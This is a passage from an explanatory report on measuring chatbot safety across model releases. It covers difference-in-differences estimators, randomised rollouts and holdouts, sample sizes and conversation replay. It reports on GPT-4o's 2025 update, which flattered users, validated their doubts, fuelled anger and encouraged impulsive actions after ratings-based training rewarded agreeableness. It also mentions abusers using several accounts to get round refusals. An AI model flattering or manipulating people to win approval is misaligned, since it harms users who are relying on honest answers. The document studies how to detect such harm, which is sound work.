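A real release has many weeks and many switching dates. The usual way to handle them is a regression that gives every user and every week its own level:

harm rate = user's level + week's level + *b* × (1 on the new version, 0 on the old)

Economists call this two-way fixed effects. With two groups and two weeks, *b* equals the simple difference-in-differences. Adding a third week to the example shows how the method can give a wrong estimate. Bold figures are for the new version.

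| Harmful events per 100,000 messages | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | 40 | **36** | **30** |
| Late adopters | 20 | 20 | **16** |

Suppose the rates would have stayed at 40 and 20 without the release. The version effect on early adopters is then −4 in their first week and −10 in their second, and the effect on late adopters is −4. These three effects average −6, but the regression gives −1 if both groups send the same number of messages.

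Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that the regression estimate is a weighted average of every comparison between two groups and two periods in the data. Here there are two such comparisons, with equal weight:

- From week one to week two, early adopters switch and late adopters don't. The result is (36 − 40) − (20 − 20) = −4, which is correct.
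- From week two to week three, late adopters switch, and the regression uses the early adopters as the comparison group although they are already on the new version. The result is (16 − 20) − (30 − 36) = +2. Late adopters improved by 4, but early adopters improved by a further 6, so the switch appears to have done harm.

The average of −4 and +2 is −1. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) calls comparisons of the second type "forbidden".

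de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, worked out the weight that the regression gives to each effect, using the same layout of two groups and three periods. The weight depends on how far a group's actual use of the new version in a given week exceeds what its average and the week's average would predict. Early adopters spend two of the three weeks on the new version, and in week three everybody is on it, so the prediction for early adopters in week three is 117%. Their actual use is only 100%, which is below the prediction, so that week's effect gets a negative weight:

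*b* = 1 × (−4) + ½ × (−4) − ½ × (−10) = −1

A larger benefit to early adopters in week three makes the new version look worse. If their rate had fallen to 26 instead of 30, the regression would give +1, an apparent increase in harm, even though the new version reduced harm for every group in every week. *Regression Not-to-the-Mean* (2026) describes the same problem in research on overdose deaths, where the estimate can be positive even if every true effect is negative.

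The problem arises when the effect changes over time. If early adopters had stayed at 36 in week three, both comparisons would give −4. According to the survey *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), the regression still gives a proper weighted average in a staggered release if the effect differs between groups but stays constant over time. The survey describes constant effects as often implausible, and they would be for a chatbot, since harm might keep falling as people learn what the new version refuses, or rise again as they find ways round its safeguards.

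Including people who stay on the old version throughout makes the regression more reliable but doesn't fully fix it. Suppose a third group of the same size stays on the old version and has 10 events every week. The regression then gives an estimate of −4. Effects no longer get negative weights, but the early adopters' second week on the new version gets a weight of zero, so the estimate leaves out the largest improvement.

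### Three ways to repair the estimate

The best-known fixes all avoid using people who have already switched as the comparison group. They can't recover the −6 from the original two groups without further assumptions, because nobody in them is still on the old version by week three. They can recover it with the third group, whose members stay on the old version until at least week four.

In *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018) group people by when they switched and estimate a separate effect for each group in each period. Each estimate is the group's change in harm rate since its last week on the old version, minus the change over the same weeks among people who hadn't yet switched.

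| | Group's own change | Change among people still on the old version | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopters, week 2 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Early adopters, week 3 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Late adopters, week 3 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

The team then chooses how to average these effects. The overall average is −6. Averaging by time since the switch shows that the improvement grew, from −4 in people's first week on the new version to −10 in their second.

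The economists Liyang Sun and Sarah Abraham studied another common regression, which replaces the single *b* with a separate effect for each week before or after the switch. They showed that its estimate for one week can include effects from other weeks. Their method instead estimates a separate effect for every combination of switching group and weeks since switching, then averages across the groups, weighting each by its size. Borusyak and colleagues note that, without extra information about users, the result equals that of a version of Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. In the example, Sun and Abraham's method gives −4 and −10.

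Borusyak and colleagues' own method predicts what would have happened on the old version:

1. Estimate each user's level and each week's level, using only data from before people switched.
2. Add the two levels to predict each switcher's rate if they had stayed on the old version.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual rate.
4. Average the differences, with whatever weights suit the question.

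The predictions in the example are 40 for early adopters in both week two and week three, and 20 for late adopters in week three. The differences are again −4, −10 and −4.

The main advantage of this method is precision, because it uses every week before the switch, not just the last one. When Borusyak and colleagues tried it on data about how American households spent tax rebates, the margins of error from Sun and Abraham's method were 2 to 3.5 times as wide. The added precision could let a team detect a change in a rare harm that it would otherwise miss, but the team must assume that trends were parallel throughout the earlier weeks. A changing effect can also matter a lot. In the rebate data, most of the extra spending came in the first month, and the new estimates were about half the size of earlier ones.

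The repairs assume that people who switch don't go back, but some ChatGPT subscribers returned to GPT-4o after trying GPT-5. *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) treats such reversals separately. An estimator by de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille allows for them by comparing groups whose version changed from one period to the next with groups whose version didn't.

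For most uses, Baker and colleagues currently advise estimating each comparison between two groups and two periods, then combining the results. They also recommend deciding which average effect to measure before choosing a method. For a safety team, that includes deciding whether to weight by messages or by users.

### How often the choice of method matters

The failure in the three-week example is unusually severe. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-ran 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers. Replacing the standard regression with a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's changed the sign of about 15% of the estimates, and using Borusyak and colleagues' method changed the sign of 12%. In fewer than 4% of cases, the sign changed and the two estimates differed by more than chance would explain. In the typical analysis, negative weights made up only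 1.4% of the total weight.

Sign changes were more common when more of the data came from units treated from the start. For a chatbot, these would be people who already had the new version when the logs begin, such as early-access testers. Borusyak and colleagues' method and the standard regression disagreed on the sign less often when more units were never treated.

The corrected methods also give less precise estimates. In Hull's sample, margins of error were on average 40% wider with the Callaway and Sant'Anna approach than with the standard regression, and 9% wider with Borusyak and colleagues'. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) argues that negative weights don't necessarily rule a method out, because parallel trends are at best an approximation anyway.

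*When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) suggests keeping the simpler regression when the effect follows the same course in every group. In the example, a regression with a separate effect for each week since the switch recovers −4 and −10 from the original two groups alone. It assumes that the new version has the same effect in late adopters' first week as in early adopters' first week. If the late adopters' true effect were −2, so that their rate fell only to 18, the regression would give −12 instead of −10 for the early adopters' second week. Early and late adopters of an AI model may well respond differently, so a safety team has little reason to rely on this assumption.

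### When people switch because their use is changing

All these methods, old and new, assume parallel trends. The assumption fails if people switch because something in their lives or plans has changed.

Suppose some early adopters switch because they are preparing a fraud and want the most capable model. Their plans would have raised the group's harm rate from 40 to 50 on either version. The new version prevents 4 of those 50 events, so the rate is 46. Late adopters stay at 20, so the difference-in-differences estimate is +6, although the new version's true effect is -4. A legitimate new project could bias the estimate in the same way if it involved topics where the chatbot more often goes wrong.

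The error can also make the new version look better than it is. Someone might try it after an unusually bad week in which the old one kept refusing their requests. Their rate would probably have fallen back anyway, but the method treats the fall as an effect of the new version. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille state that their results assume this kind of switching doesn't happen. Economists call it Ashenfelter's dip, after a study of job training, where people often enrol just after their earnings have dropped.

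Matching users on past records often won't help, because a user may start a new project and switch to the new model on the same day. Only randomising the switch dates would reliably make them independent of when projects start.

### Trends that are parallel in ratios but not in differences

Seasonal changes can also break the assumption when the two groups start from different rates. Suppose exam season raises everyone's harm rate by 20%, so the early adopters' rate goes from 40 to 48 and the late adopters' from 20 to 24. If the new version has no effect, the estimate is still 8 − 4 = +4. If it cuts harm by 10%, the early adopters' rate is 43.2 instead of 48, and the estimate is 3.2 − 4 = −0.8, although the true reduction is 4.8.

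Dividing instead of subtracting solves this particular problem. The early adopters' rate is 43.2/40 = 1.08 times its earlier level, and the late adopters' is 1.2 times. Dividing 1.08 by 1.2 gives 0.9, which correctly shows the 10% cut.

But ratios give the wrong answer when an outside event adds the same amount to both groups. If a news story adds 4 to each rate and the versions are equally safe, early adopters go from 40 to 44 and late adopters from 20 to 24. The differences are equal, but the early adopters' rate has grown by a factor of 1.1 and the late adopters' by 1.2. Dividing 1.1 by 1.2 gives 0.92, an apparent 8% cut in harm. When the groups start at different levels and the overall rate is moving, trends can't be parallel in both differences and ratios. Data from past seasons can show which scale fits better. If the two scales lead to different conclusions and the team has no such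 data, it can't tell from the logs whether the new version helped.

### Banned accounts and withdrawn versions

Following the same users becomes harder when some of them drop out of the data. If the company bans a few abusive early adopters, cutting that group's harm rate from 40 to about 20, and bans nobody in the late group, comparing group averages makes the new version appear to have reduced the rate by about 20.

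Comparing each remaining account with its own past avoids this error, because those accounts also had a rate of about 20 before the bans. But the result then covers only people the company didn't ban. If the new version makes serious abuse easier, and the company quickly bans the people who take advantage of that, the analysis will leave out the accounts with the largest increase in harm. A team should report bans among each version's users alongside the harm rate, and check whether the company enforced its rules equally strictly on both versions.

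Missing users also make the choice of method more important. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, repeated Hull's test on 355 analyses from marketing and management journals. The estimated effect changed sign in 25% of comparisons using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method and 18% using Borusyak and colleagues'. Most of the disagreement came from data in which units entered or left, or in which every unit was eventually treated. The old and new estimates had correlations of 0.92 and 0.99 when the same units stayed throughout or each period had a fresh sample, but 0.47 and 0.55 when units came and went. In one dataset, averaging whichever units were present in each period gave an effect of the opposite sign from following only the units present in both.

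Once the company withdraws the old version, the comparison group disappears. To learn whether the new version's effect lasts six months, a team needs some users to stay on the old version for six months. Users who choose to stay that long may be a poor comparison group, as with the small group of subscribers who kept GPT-4o.

### Checking trends before the release

A team can't directly test the assumption that the two groups' harm rates would have kept parallel trends without the switch, but it can check whether the trends were parallel beforehand by plotting both groups' rates for several weeks when everyone was on the old version. If the gap was already growing, the assumption is hard to defend.

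The check for parallel trends should use only data from before people switched. Sun and Abraham found that in the standard regression, which estimates a separate effect for each week, changes after the switch can distort the estimates for the weeks before it. This can make parallel trends appear to diverge or hide a real divergence.

Passing the check is weak evidence when harm is rare. Suppose early and late adopters each send a million messages a week, with about 400 harmful events in the early group and 200 in the late one. Even if the events are independent, chance alone can move a week-to-week difference-in-differences estimate by about 7 events per 100,000 messages in either direction. A true effect of −4 per 100,000 would be statistically significant only about one time in five.

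A slow divergence is even harder to detect. If the gap between the groups grew by 1 point a week, a test of the trend over the four weeks before the release would miss it about 85% of the time. Four more weeks of that drift after the release would add 4 points to the estimate, enough to cancel the version's first-week effect. In practice the test would probably miss the drift even more often, because a few users can account for many of the events.

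Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the pass-or-fail test with bounds. The team studying the release assumes that trends diverged afterward by no more than some multiple of the largest divergence seen before it, then calculates the range of effects consistent with that assumption.

Suppose the gap between early and late adopters in the four weeks before the switch was 20, 21, 19 and 20, so the largest weekly change was 2. If the gap could have changed by up to 2 a week afterwards even without the switch, the first-week effect of −4 becomes a range from −6 to −2. The second-week effect of −10 becomes a range from −14 to −6, because two weeks of changes could add up to 4. If the gap could have changed by up to 4 a week, the ranges are −8 to 0 and −18 to −2. The first-week improvement is therefore certain only if the gap would have changed by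 less than 4 a week, and the second-week improvement only if it would have changed by less than 5.

The full method also allows for chance, which widens the ranges. With a million messages a week in each group, chance alone would often change the gap by 4 or more before the release, and the first-week range would then include zero. A team couldn't tell from its data whether the version helped in that week, even though the ordinary trend check could easily have passed on the same data.

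### ChatGPT adoption and web searches

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) applied these methods to people who chose when to start using ChatGPT. It used desktop browsing data from 45,386 American households between October 2024 and July 2025, and the outcome was the number of searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo. Searches are far more common than harmful events, but most of the difficulties are the same.

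The researchers counted a household as adopting ChatGPT in the first of at least three consecutive weeks of use. They compared 1,008 adopters with households that would adopt later, using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method. Households that never adopted might have systematically different search habits, so the researchers left them out.

Before adopting ChatGPT, adopters made about 35 searches a week. In the adoption week and the three weeks after it, they made about 9 more searches a week than the comparison group's trend implied. By weeks 20 to 30, they made about 14 fewer, a fall of 39%. The two groups' trends did not detectably diverge before adoption, but Shi and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused the decline. The initial rise may mean that people started using ChatGPT when they began a job search or a new project, which would have changed their searches anyway.

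They then looked for an effect of ChatGPT's web search feature, which OpenAI opened to people without an account on 5 February 2025. If the feature replaces ordinary searches, households that adopted ChatGPT after that date should cut back on those searches sooner. This appeared to happen, as the change in weekly searches over the first 20 weeks of use was 12.8 lower among later adopters than among earlier ones.

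But the set of later adopters in that average changed over time. The data ended in July, so households that started in May contributed only to the first few weeks. Of 597 later adopters in the adoption week, only 54 remained in the analysis by week 19. When Shi and colleagues used only those 54 households for the whole period, the contrast shrank from −12.8 to −7.5, with a margin of error that includes zero. Much of the apparent difference came from households that started using ChatGPT regularly in late February or later.

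Early-adopter confounding can return even when each comparison is valid. In the first months after a release, only early adopters have used the new version for long. If harm seems to fall between people's first and tenth weeks on it, this may be because the tenth-week figure covers only early adopters, who may respond differently. Comparing the same people at both points, as Shi and colleagues did, removes this problem but can leave very few people.

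OpenAI chose the February date, so the researchers also used it to study households that were already using ChatGPT without an account. All of them gained the search feature on the same day, so there were no ChatGPT users without it to compare them with. The researchers instead compared 945 of these households with 429 that had used Google's chatbot Gemini. This assumes parallel trends between the two companies' users, which is a stronger assumption than parallel trends between early and late users of one product.

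ChatGPT use rose after the change, but the researchers found no detectable overall change in ordinary searches. Among households that had searched less beforehand, searches fell by about 36%. Four months earlier, the July 2026 version of the study had reported an average fall of 9.4% from data covering the same ten months, according to PPC Land's *Wider ChatGPT Search access cuts traditional search 9.4%, study finds*. In the November version, Shi and colleagues say they chose their method and the split between households after comparing alternatives, and they describe their statistical tests for this comparison as exploratory.

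## What does randomising the release settle?

When a company decides at random who gets the new version, users can't choose it for themselves. If the groups with and without the new version are both large, they contain almost the same shares of heavy users, programmers, people in distress and people planning a fraud, even if the company has no records of these traits. Any difference in harm rates that is too big to be chance must then come from the new version, or from something else the company did to only one group.

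This protection applies to the groups as the company assigned them. An analyst who drops users because of what they did after assignment can reintroduce early-adopter confounding.

### Randomising an offer

Many companies can offer an update at random but can't make people install it. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in harm rates between everyone who was offered the update and everyone who wasn't, whether or not they installed it.

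*Compliance bias in mobile experiments* (Percival, 2018) explains how this works at Google Play, Google's app store, using the example of a game developer who shows some players a pop-up offering a new version. The most active players tend to update first. At first, few players have updated, so the intention-to-treat effect is close to zero even if the update makes a big difference to those who have it.

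The same thing happens with the invented chatbot from earlier, where the new version cuts everyone's harm rate by 30% and heavy users switch first. Suppose the company randomly assigns 100,000 users to be offered the new version and another 100,000 to be left out. The table shows harmful events per 100,000 messages, with differences calculated before rounding.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
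|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone not offered the new version | 27.9 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Everyone offered the new version | 23.8 | 22.1 | 20.9 | 19.5 |
| **Intention-to-treat effect** | −4.1 | −5.7 | −6.9 | −8.4 |
| **Only those who accepted, minus everyone not offered** | +6.1 | 0.0 | −4.9 | −8.4 |

The intention-to-treat effect has the right sign every week but is too small until everyone has switched. The last row includes only the people who accepted the offer and compares them with the comparison group. In week one they have 6.1 more harmful events, because 77% of their messages come from the riskier heavy users. This happens even though the new version is safer and the company randomised the offer. Twitch made a similar comparison when it grouped people by whether they had installed its update.

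### The effect on people who accept

The team can recover the effect on acceptors without knowing anything about them. Let *c* be the share of messages that come from people who accept the offer when they get it. Because the assignment is random, the other group contains the same share of such people, even though nobody can identify them. As before, *N* is a harm rate on the new version and *O* is one on the old version:

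offered group's rate = *c* × *N*(acceptors) + (1 − *c*) × *O*(refusers)

other group's rate = *c* × *O*(acceptors) + (1 − *c*) × *O*(refusers)

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the refusers and leaves *c* × [*N*(acceptors) − *O*(acceptors)]. Therefore:

**effect on acceptors = intention-to-treat effect ÷ take-up rate**

In week one, acceptors send 390,000 of the offered group's 1.4 million messages, or 27.9%. Dividing −4.05 by 0.279 gives −14.5, the true effect on the people who switched.

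The take-up rate has to use the same unit as the harm rate. Only 15% of users accept in week one, and dividing the per-message difference by 0.15 would give −27, almost twice the true effect. If the new version also changes how much people write, it changes the share of messages, so counting harmful events per assigned user is safer. The group without the offer has 3.90 events per 1,000 users and the offered group has 3.33. Dividing the difference by 15% gives a reduction of 3.8 events per 1,000 acceptors, or 30% of the 12.6 they would otherwise have had.

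The formula assumes that the offer affects harm only through the new version. If the pop-up offering the update prompts people to test the old version's limits and then decline, the formula wrongly counts their behaviour as an effect of the new version. It also assumes that one user's version doesn't affect another user's harm rate.

Some people may get the new version without an offer, though Percival found that well below 1% of users did. If it happens more often, the team divides the difference in harm rates between the groups by the difference in take-up. With 28% of messages on the new version in one group and 3% in the other, it would divide by 0.25. The result describes people who switched because of the offer, provided nobody would refuse the update if offered it but seek it out if not.

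In the example, the effect on acceptors shrinks from −14.5 in week one to −12.0, −9.8 and −8.4 over the next three weeks. The model doesn't change, but later acceptors have less harm to prevent. Percival's estimate for people who had updated also fell over time, and the update had a larger effect on people who were more likely to upgrade. So an unbiased estimate for early adopters can still be a poor forecast for everyone else.

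Percival dealt with this by calculating propensity scores for upgrading and dividing users into 20 bands by score. One analysis compared users who had updated with users in the same band who had been offered the update but hadn't installed it. This worked badly in the top bands, because few users there had left the update uninstalled. Comparing the updaters with similar users who had never been offered the update worked better, and the early and late estimates agreed more closely.

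Unlike dividing by take-up, matching shows how the effect varies between users. But as with any propensity score, its accuracy is limited by the quality of the user records. A safety team could divide by take-up for its main result and use matching to see which users benefit.

### When updating itself changes the results

Microsoft found that even an update that leaves a program unchanged can appear to have large effects. *A/A’/B Testing* describes a check on the method Microsoft used to compare versions of Teams, its workplace chat and meetings program. One random group kept the current version, while the other received a request to update to an identical copy with a different version number. The groups' results should have matched, but many measures differed by more than chance would explain.

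Part of the problem was that daily users updated sooner than weekly ones, so people on the new version were more active. Comparing everyone in both groups removed this bias, but many differences remained. Updating forces Teams to restart, which clears the memory it has built up. The program then performs better, and people may use it more.

The team decided against looking only at people who had restarted Teams, because the update request made people in one group more likely to restart, and the restriction would have introduced a new difference between the groups. Instead, they added a group that also had to update, but only to a relabelled copy of the current version.

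The researchers then repeated the check. When they compared everyone who kept the original version with everyone asked to install the relabelled copy, about 30% of measures differed at the 0.001 significance level, compared with the 0.1% or so expected by chance. When both groups had to update to identical copies, about as many measures differed as chance would predict.

In this second comparison, the analysts could compare just the people who had updated, because both groups had received the same request and so similar people had accepted it. This wouldn't work if only one of the updates promised new features, because the two updates would attract different people.

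Microsoft now creates a relabelled copy of the current version whenever it tests a new one. In one of these tests, the team found several problems with a real release and stopped to investigate.

An AI company could similarly announce a new model to two random groups but keep one of them on the old model. Suppose the old model normally produces 10 harmful events per 100,000 messages. People who think they have a new model test its limits, which raises the old model's rate to 13. The rate in the group that actually gets the new model is 11. The new model therefore looks 10% worse when compared with users who heard no announcement, but it is about 15% better than the old model when both groups heard the same announcement.

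This would mean telling some users something untrue. A company can avoid that by switching one group to the new model without announcing it, so that neither group has a launch to react to. A silent test shows what the model does in ordinary use, but not how people will behave during a publicised release.

### Assigning the model on the company's servers

A chatbot company can usually avoid the take-up problem because it runs the model on its own servers. It can choose accounts at random and send their next messages to the new model without users having to install or accept anything. The intention-to-treat effect is then the average effect of the new model on everyone in the test.

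*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta randomised the release of new models for the AI characters that people chat to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta typically gave the updated model to a random 10% of traffic, kept another 10% on the current model, and compared the two over seven days. Of the eight versions it tested after the public launch in July 2024, seven increased engagement. The other barely changed the number of people engaging but reduced how much they engaged by 2.9%.

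These online results are about engagement. Meta measured false refusals and instruction violations mainly on separate sets of test conversations, and required each model to pass safety evaluations before deployment. In principle, Meta could have used the same random groups to measure harm rates in real use.

One of Meta's two engagement measures, "engagement depth", also introduces filtering into a randomised test, because it averages engagement only among people who engaged at all. Suppose 500 people in each group would send 20 messages each on either model, and the new model attracts another 50 who send two each. The average falls from 20 to 18.4, although nobody is sending fewer messages. A harm rate calculated only among active users can be distorted in the same way if the new version affects who is active.

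Users assigned to a new version on the server don't always get all their answers from it. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI switched people who had reached their usage limits to a smaller version of the model. If a new version leads people to write more, more of them will reach the limit, and some of their messages will be recorded under the smaller model's name. The team should therefore analyse users by the group they were assigned to, not by the model that answered each message.

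Nor does control over assignment make a release random. When OpenAI releases models by subscription plan, users have already sorted themselves into groups.

### Random waves and holdouts

A company can release a new version to all its users and still run an experiment if it moves them over in waves, in random order. During each wave, the users still waiting are a fair comparison group for those who have moved. The estimators for staggered releases can then combine the waves without assumptions about why people switched.

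*Mobile App Rewrites via Dual Boot* (Nijhara, Saluja and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta released an iPhone app in waves after rewriting it from scratch. A single download contained both the old and new versions, and each time the app started, it ran the version assigned by Meta's servers. Meta moved 1% of users to the new version, then 10%, 50% and 100%, pausing between waves to check the results and fix problems. It returned to the old version several times during testing, which required only a change of settings.

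Meta also kept a holdout, a reserved share of users who stayed on the old version. The holdout matters most late in a release, when hardly anyone else is still on the old version to compare against. Because the groups differed greatly in size, Meta compared rates per user instead of totals.

The first time someone opened the combined app, it always loaded the old version while it fetched their assignment. Meta excluded that session for both groups. Excluding it only for people assigned to the new version would have made the groups differ in how long they had been using the app.

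Only some of the comparisons in this release were fair. Meta assigned many new users to the new version, and new users differ from existing ones in many ways. It also let some existing users opt in or switch back, and those who opted in were early adopters by choice. Nijhara and colleagues treat a fall in the share of people switching back as a sign that the new app was improving, but later waves may also have reached people who were less inclined to switch back.

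Even a "permanent" holdout ends when the company removes the old version, as Meta eventually did.

### How large the test has to be

Serious harm is rare, so a randomised test needs a lot of data. Suppose a team wants to detect a fall from 10 to 8 harmful events per 100,000 messages. It accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of messages needed in each group is about:

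*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p* + *q*) ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

Here the harm rates *p* and *q* are 0.00010 and 0.00008. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is about 3.5 million messages per group, or roughly 250,000 users for one week at 14 messages per user per week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, so both groups together would have needed only about 0.1% of them.

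That calculation treats each harmful event as independent, but events cluster within users. If every affected user has two harmful messages, the test needs twice as much data, or about 7 million messages per group. If nine in ten affected users have one harmful message and the tenth has 11, the average is still two, but the test needs about 23 million. A few very abusive accounts can noticeably change the result, depending on which group they land in.

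Errors by the automated grader can matter even more. The grader in the earlier example catches 90% of harmful messages but also flags one harmless message in 1,000. A true fall from 10 to 8 harmful messages per 100,000 therefore reduces flags only from 109 to 107, and the test needs about 52 million messages per group. If a careful second check removed all the false flags, the test would need about 4 million. Randomisation also can't correct for a grader that is more likely to flag the new version's writing style.

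Low take-up also greatly increases the number of messages needed. If only a quarter of the offered group's messages use the new version, a fall from 10 to 8 among those messages lowers the group's overall rate only to 9.5. Detecting that would take about 61 million messages per group, which is a strong reason to assign models on the server when possible.

### The tests before GPT-4o's flattering update

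On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that had done well in a randomised test but made the model excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours.

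Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used ChatGPT. The results suggested that people liked the update. The Decoder, citing a New York Times investigation, reports that a version labelled "HH" was the favourite in the tests because people came back to ChatGPT more often.

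Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off, and The Decoder reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned against releasing HH. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and its other evaluations generally looked good. It released the update because users had responded positively, and later said that decision was wrong.

Early-adopter confounding doesn't explain this mistake. The test may well have measured correctly that people liked the update, but that was the wrong thing to measure. People often enjoy flattery, so the behaviour that caused the problem could have improved the ratings and brought people back. OpenAI had also added users' ratings to the update's training signals, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable.

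OpenAI promised to improve its A/B tests and to stop releases over behaviour problems even when the tests look good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try models before release. Volunteers may well notice problems that other tests miss, but they choose to be early adopters, so comparing their harm rate with everyone else's would bring back the bias that the randomised test avoids.

### Safety results from randomised tests in 2026

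OpenAI publishes safety reports called system cards with its new models. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on self-harm in tests before release, but that OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm in what it calls "online experimentation". The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the same for self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

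The contrast was sharpest for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update, reports that the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules in simulated conversations about self-harm rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9%. Again, OpenAI saw no increase online.

Both results could be correct. OpenAI deliberately made the simulated conversations difficult, and the situations in which the new model does worse may be rare in ordinary use. But the online test may have been too small to detect an increase. None of the three cards gives the harm rates, the number of users or how OpenAI assigned them. With a million messages per group and a usual rate of 10 events per 100,000, a test would miss a 20% increase about three times in four, even if the events were independent. OpenAI says it will keep monitoring each model and investigate why the results differ.

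### When one user's version affects another's harm

Misuse can break the assumption that one group's version doesn't affect the other group, because people who abuse chatbots may have several accounts. If the company randomly assigns each account to one of two equal groups, someone with five accounts has about a 94% chance of having at least one in each.

A person with accounts in both groups can use whichever version complies. Suppose each group would have 100 harmful events on the old version, and the new version refuses all of these requests. If everyone responsible switches to an account that still has the old version, the new version has no harmful events and the old one has 200. The measured difference is then 200, although the new version would have prevented 100 in each group. Assigning accounts that share a phone number, payment card or device to the same version reduces this problem,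 but careful abusers will avoid sharing these between accounts.

Users who share ways around safeguards cause a similar problem. If one user in a million finds such a method in the first week, a test with 100,000 people will probably produce none, while a release to 100 million will produce about 100. A small test can therefore badly underestimate the harm rate in a large release, even if its estimate is correct for a small one. If the method also works on the old version, harm will rise in both groups, and comparing them will not reveal the increase.

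A company can randomly assign each version to whole workplaces or countries instead of individual users, so that people who influence each other mostly have the same version. This works fairly well for colleagues who share tips, but not for a public forum that anyone can read. It also leaves far fewer units to randomise. With 20 countries in each group, an election or a school holiday in a few of them could easily look like an effect of the model.

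### Effects that build over months

Meta's tests lasted seven days, which is too short to show whether people gradually become dependent on a chatbot. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A model that agrees with everything may be pleasant for a week but harmful after three months. A short test can also make a model look more harmful than it would over a longer period, if users test its limits in a burst during the first week.

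A longer holdout can detect slow effects, but it may also span several releases. Meta deployed eight versions of its character model in about nine months, so a group kept on the old version for six months would miss several updates, and a difference at the end would show their combined effect. To measure the effect of one version, the company would also have to keep a second random group on that version, without later updates.

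People will also leave during a long test, and those with the worst experiences may be the most likely to leave. Dividing the number of harmful events by the number of people originally assigned to each group avoids comparing only those who stayed, but what happened to people after they left remains unknown.

### Is it right to withhold a safer version?

The main ethical objection to a holdout is that it deliberately denies some people a safety improvement. One reply is that gradual releases already do this. On a service with 100,000 users, expanding access weekly from 1% to 10%, 50% and then 100% of users leaves people without the new version for 239,000 user-weeks in total. Keeping 1,000 people on the old version for another 23 weeks adds 23,000 user-weeks, about a tenth as much. Choosing the order at random doesn't lengthen the average wait, and is arguably fairer than making people on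 cheaper plans wait.

This is a good argument for randomising the waves but a weaker one for a long holdout. A gradual release delays the improvement briefly so that the company can catch faults. A long holdout withholds it from the same people throughout. They also probably don't know they are in an experiment, whereas participants in a medical trial normally agree to take part.

A better argument for the holdout is that the company may not know whether its fix works. The GPT-4o update was supposed to be an improvement, and people kept on the previous version were better off. That argument no longer holds once the evidence is clear, so the company should decide in advance what result would end the test. It should also use a statistical method that allows for repeated checks, because checking every day and stopping at the first significant difference produces many false alarms.

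A holdout needs only about 2 million messages to detect a fall from 10 to 8 harmful events per 100,000 when nearly everyone else has the new version, again assuming independent events. If the fix works that well, it would have prevented about 39 of the harmful events in the holdout. Allowing that many may be acceptable if the harm is mild flattery, but not if the old version encourages suicide. For harm that serious, a company with good reason to believe a fix works should give it to everyone at once and accept a less certain estimate of how much it helped.

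## Does replaying old conversations on the new model avoid the problem?

Conversation replay avoids early-adopter confounding when comparing how two models answer the same messages. The company takes past conversations, has the new model write the next reply in each, and counts the harmful replies. Nobody chooses which model to use, so it doesn't matter who would have switched first. But people may ask for different things once they have a new model, and a replay can't include those new requests.

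### How OpenAI runs a replay

OpenAI calls its method Deployment Simulation. As Williams and colleagues describe it, the company:

1. Takes a random sample of user messages from conversations with the old model, keeping each conversation up to that message and deleting the rest.
2. Has the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Uses an automated auditor to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
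4. Fixes the grader's instructions for every category, and uses the share of replies it flags as the forecast.
5. Runs the same grader on real conversations after the release, to see how accurate the forecast was.

Suppose someone sent GPT-5.2 three messages about a neighbour they believed was spying on them, and the sample includes the third message. The replay keeps GPT-5.2's first two replies, and GPT-5.4 writes only the third. The grader then checks whether that reply reinforces the belief.

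Because the company samples messages and not people, the forecast is a harm rate per message, and heavy users count for more.

### Why the user mix stays the same

The old conversations come from people who will switch on the first day as well as people who never will. In the invented example with 100,000 users, the old version had 27.9 harmful events per 100,000 messages. If the new version prevents 30% of them, a perfect replay gives the correct rate of 19.5 before anyone has switched, whereas the first week's logs give 33.9. Reweighting to a fixed user mix would also give 19.5, but only if the team could tell the heavy users from the others. Replay also removes the effects of seasons and news stories, because both models answer messages from the same weeks.

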